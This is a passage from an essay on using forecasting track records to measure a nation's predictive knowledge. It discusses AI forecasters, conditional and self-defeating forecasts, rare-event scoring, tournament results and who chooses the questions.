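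The bots on Metaculus vary widely in skill. The ten-bot team scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a simple average dilutes the better forecasts among bots too.

If AI systems joined a national panel on equal terms with people, they would soon have much of the influence, because they can answer every question while a person answers 40, and so would build long records in a single year. The skill score would then jump whenever a company released a better model, and a country could appear to have learned something when it had only bought a subscription. Comparisons between countries that use the same models would mean very little.

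Bird's account makes it hard to exclude AI on principle, because if a society knows whatever its members can find and use, an AI system's forecast seems to count too. *Knowing Science, by Alexander Bird [Book Review]* examines Bird's reasons for thinking that science may be able to do without humans altogether, and argues against the idea that a group can know what none of its members know.

Excluding AI is also hard in practice. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters use language models. It also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Any survey that people answer at home will therefore measure people working with their AI tools, even if its rules forbid AI.

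The best solution is probably to report separate scores for the same questions. The organisers could randomly choose some participants to answer in a supervised room without AI, let the others use whatever they like, and run several AI systems alone. The skill scores below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| People with any tools | 0.26 | 0.40 |
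| AI systems alone | 0.15 | 0.38 |

In this example, people have learned nothing they can use without a computer, and nearly all the progress comes from software. A school system should worry about the first row. A health ministry that only wants accurate forecasts can use the second row, though by year 5 the people add little to what the AI systems predict alone. The gap between the weighted and simple averages in the second row would also shrink if everybody consulted the same model, even if nobody understood its answers.

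### Explanation, skill and moral insight

As with Hugo's flu forecasts, a prediction may be accurate without giving a government the explanation it needs to choose a policy. Conditional forecasts help only partly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the US economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The correct answer might be yes simply because a bad economy makes voters reject the Republicans and then continues after the vote. An accurate forecast would therefore not show whether Democratic policies harm the economy.

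Nobody can rerun a real election to test a causal forecast. According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, so they can tell whether a causal forecast was right. Skill at this game may not carry over to real economies, but the experiment could at least show whether good forecasters are also good at judging causes.

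Practical skill can improve without changing the skill score. Suppose surgeons learn to perform an operation better, and the survival rate rises from 90% to 95%. Forecasters who know the current rate say 90% before the change and 95% after it, so their expected Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0475. A reference forecast based on the latest survival rate improves by the same amount, so the skill score is zero both times. The country has learned to save one more patient in twenty, but the skill score hasn't changed. Survival rates are a better measure of that kind of learning.

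Moral insight is even harder to measure this way. In 1800, someone could have accurately estimated the probability that Britain would abolish its slave trade within ten years just by counting votes in Parliament. A slave trader and an abolitionist who gave the same probability would have earned the same score. Forecasters can predict what people will come to believe about right and wrong, but the outcome does not show whether those beliefs are correct.

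Defenders can accept all this and point out that no single statistic covers everything a country values. Economists still use gross domestic product even though it leaves out unpaid housework. The comparison is fair as long as the organisers call their figure a measure of predictive knowledge. Calling it a measure of wisdom would encourage governments to neglect what it omits.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

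Karger and colleagues mention that forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic in early 2020 led to local lockdowns. A forecast that prompts such a response can be very valuable and still turn out wrong.

Suppose hospitals have an 80% chance of running out of beds if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it imposes restrictions. The government imposes restrictions whenever the collective forecast is 50% or higher.

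| Published forecast | Government's response | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Restrictions | 20% | 0.52 |
| 50% | Restrictions | 20% | 0.25 |
| 20% | None | 80% | 0.52 |

No published forecast is correct. A forecast of 50% gets the best score, but someone who knew nothing would also say 50%. Forecasters who care about their records would therefore learn to be vague when a clear warning is most useful.

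One remedy is to ask for two conditional forecasts, one with restrictions and one without, and to score only the one whose condition comes true. A forecaster can then say 20% with restrictions and 80% without, and not contradict herself. But if the government acts, the 80% forecast that led it to act never gets a score, so people who exaggerate dangers would not lose influence. Another remedy is to keep the forecasts secret until the outcome is known. That works for questions about football or rainfall, where a warning changes nothing, but it would be indefensible in an epidemic.

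The organisers could therefore base the yearly score mainly on events that the survey is unlikely to affect, and publish warnings separately. This would make the score more trustworthy but exclude some of the most useful knowledge a society has, such as central bankers' knowledge of how to control inflation, which may have made inflation harder to forecast.

### Rare and distant events

Track records build up very slowly for rare events. Suppose one person gives a nuclear accident a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. Each year without an accident favours the second person only slightly, because their forecast made it 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as likely as the first person's did. It would take about 254 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the second person by ten to one.

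The wait can be shorter when similar events could happen in many places. If the question concerned coups in 190 countries and the countries were independent, 254 country-years would pass in 16 months. The wait cannot be shortened this way for a catastrophe that would affect the whole world at once.

There is little evidence so far on whether people with good short-term records can also be trusted on distant questions, which Rethink Priorities describes as an important question to investigate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster with range on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. This suggests short-range results can show which subjects are worth forecasting further ahead, though not necessarily which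 people to believe.

The most direct test comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted near-term events and threats to humanity's survival, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have settled. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes.

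| | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | Happened | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The experts were less wrong about AI, and the superforecasters were less wrong about climate technology. A track record built on one subject would have given the wrong group more weight on the other subject. AI has kept surprising forecasters. According to Alexander, top forecasters in summer 2026 gave it only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, which it went on to do.

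In the tournament, people's short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various catastrophes were. Weighting these participants by their short-term records would therefore probably have changed the collective estimate of the risks very little. Short-term skill may still help with distant questions, since nobody yet knows whose estimates of the risks are right. More of the questions settle in 2030, and those results will show whether accuracy over two or three years carries over to eight.

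There are other reasons to be cautious about the results from the 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such formulas and makes it hard to tell who is skilled. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

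For distant questions, a survey should therefore publish the range of opinion among both experts and proven forecasters, and leave those forecasts out of the yearly score. It can still ask about early signs that can be checked sooner. For example, someone who expects an AI catastrophe by 2100 may also expect particular AI capabilities by 2030.

### Who sets the questions, and who has the influence

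If a government uses the collective forecast, a small, unelected group gains political influence. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that superforecasters are a tiny minority of a self-selected group, and that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. *Asking Better Questions* adds that replacing the usual experts with top forecasters has political drawbacks, which are justified only if forecasting works.

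The choice of weights can change a policy decision even when forecasters only estimate what will happen and elected politicians decide what to do about it. Defenders usually reply by pointing to this division of roles, which is helpful but incomplete. Suppose evacuating a town costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million of harm if a river flooded. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. If the simple average is 3% and the weighted forecast is 8%, the choice of weights determines whether people have to leave their homes.

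The decision to evacuate also depends on values. If the council values the harm at €50 million because lives are at risk, the threshold falls to 2%, and both forecasts support evacuation. The council and the residents should decide how to value the harm, however good the forecasters' records are.

Values can even affect what counts as the outcome. Miller discusses an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which four studies of the chemical dioxin used the same slides of rat liver but classified some of them differently. Douglas argues that scientists should classify borderline slides as diseased if society worries most about cancer, and as healthy if it worries most about excessive regulation. If a survey asked whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, the people running it would face the same choice when they settled the question, and their decision would change some forecasters' weights.

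Choosing the questions is probably the greatest source of power. A panel that predicts house prices every month but never evictions will direct officials' attention to homeowners. Good Judgment says it takes topics from decision-makers, and criticises ForecastBench for asking whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. But decision-makers have their own interests, and a minister might prefer not to ask whether hospital waiting lists will grow.

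It would be fairer to give everyone an equal say in choosing the questions and to use track records only to weight the answers. A randomly selected group of citizens could propose topics and set each field's share of the questions, while technical staff write the exact wording. Similarly, under the philosopher Helen Longino's idea of "tempered equality", which Miller describes, intellectual capacity may determine who takes part in a scientific discussion, but race and gender may not. Weighting by track record fits this principle if everyone has a real chance to build one, which means paying participants for their time and accepting answers by phone or on paper.

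Influence over policy also gives forecasters a new reason to be dishonest. Someone with 4% of the total weight who wants a lockdown could report 100% instead of an honest 40% and raise the collective forecast by 2.4 points. A proper scoring rule penalizes this, but an activist may accept one bad score. Limiting everyone to 1% of the weight would reduce the effect to 0.6 points.

Defenders can fairly add that influence is already unequal. Ministers listen to advisers, donors and newspaper columnists, few of whom publish scores that anyone can check. Forecasters with track records can lose their influence by being wrong, and a government that overrules them can explain why. But the government should know which subjects they tend to get wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, the biases found in the analysis of a million settled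 contracts affected some highly consequential areas. A government could reasonably follow the panel closely on subjects where its forecasts have been accurate, and treat it as one adviser among several elsewhere.
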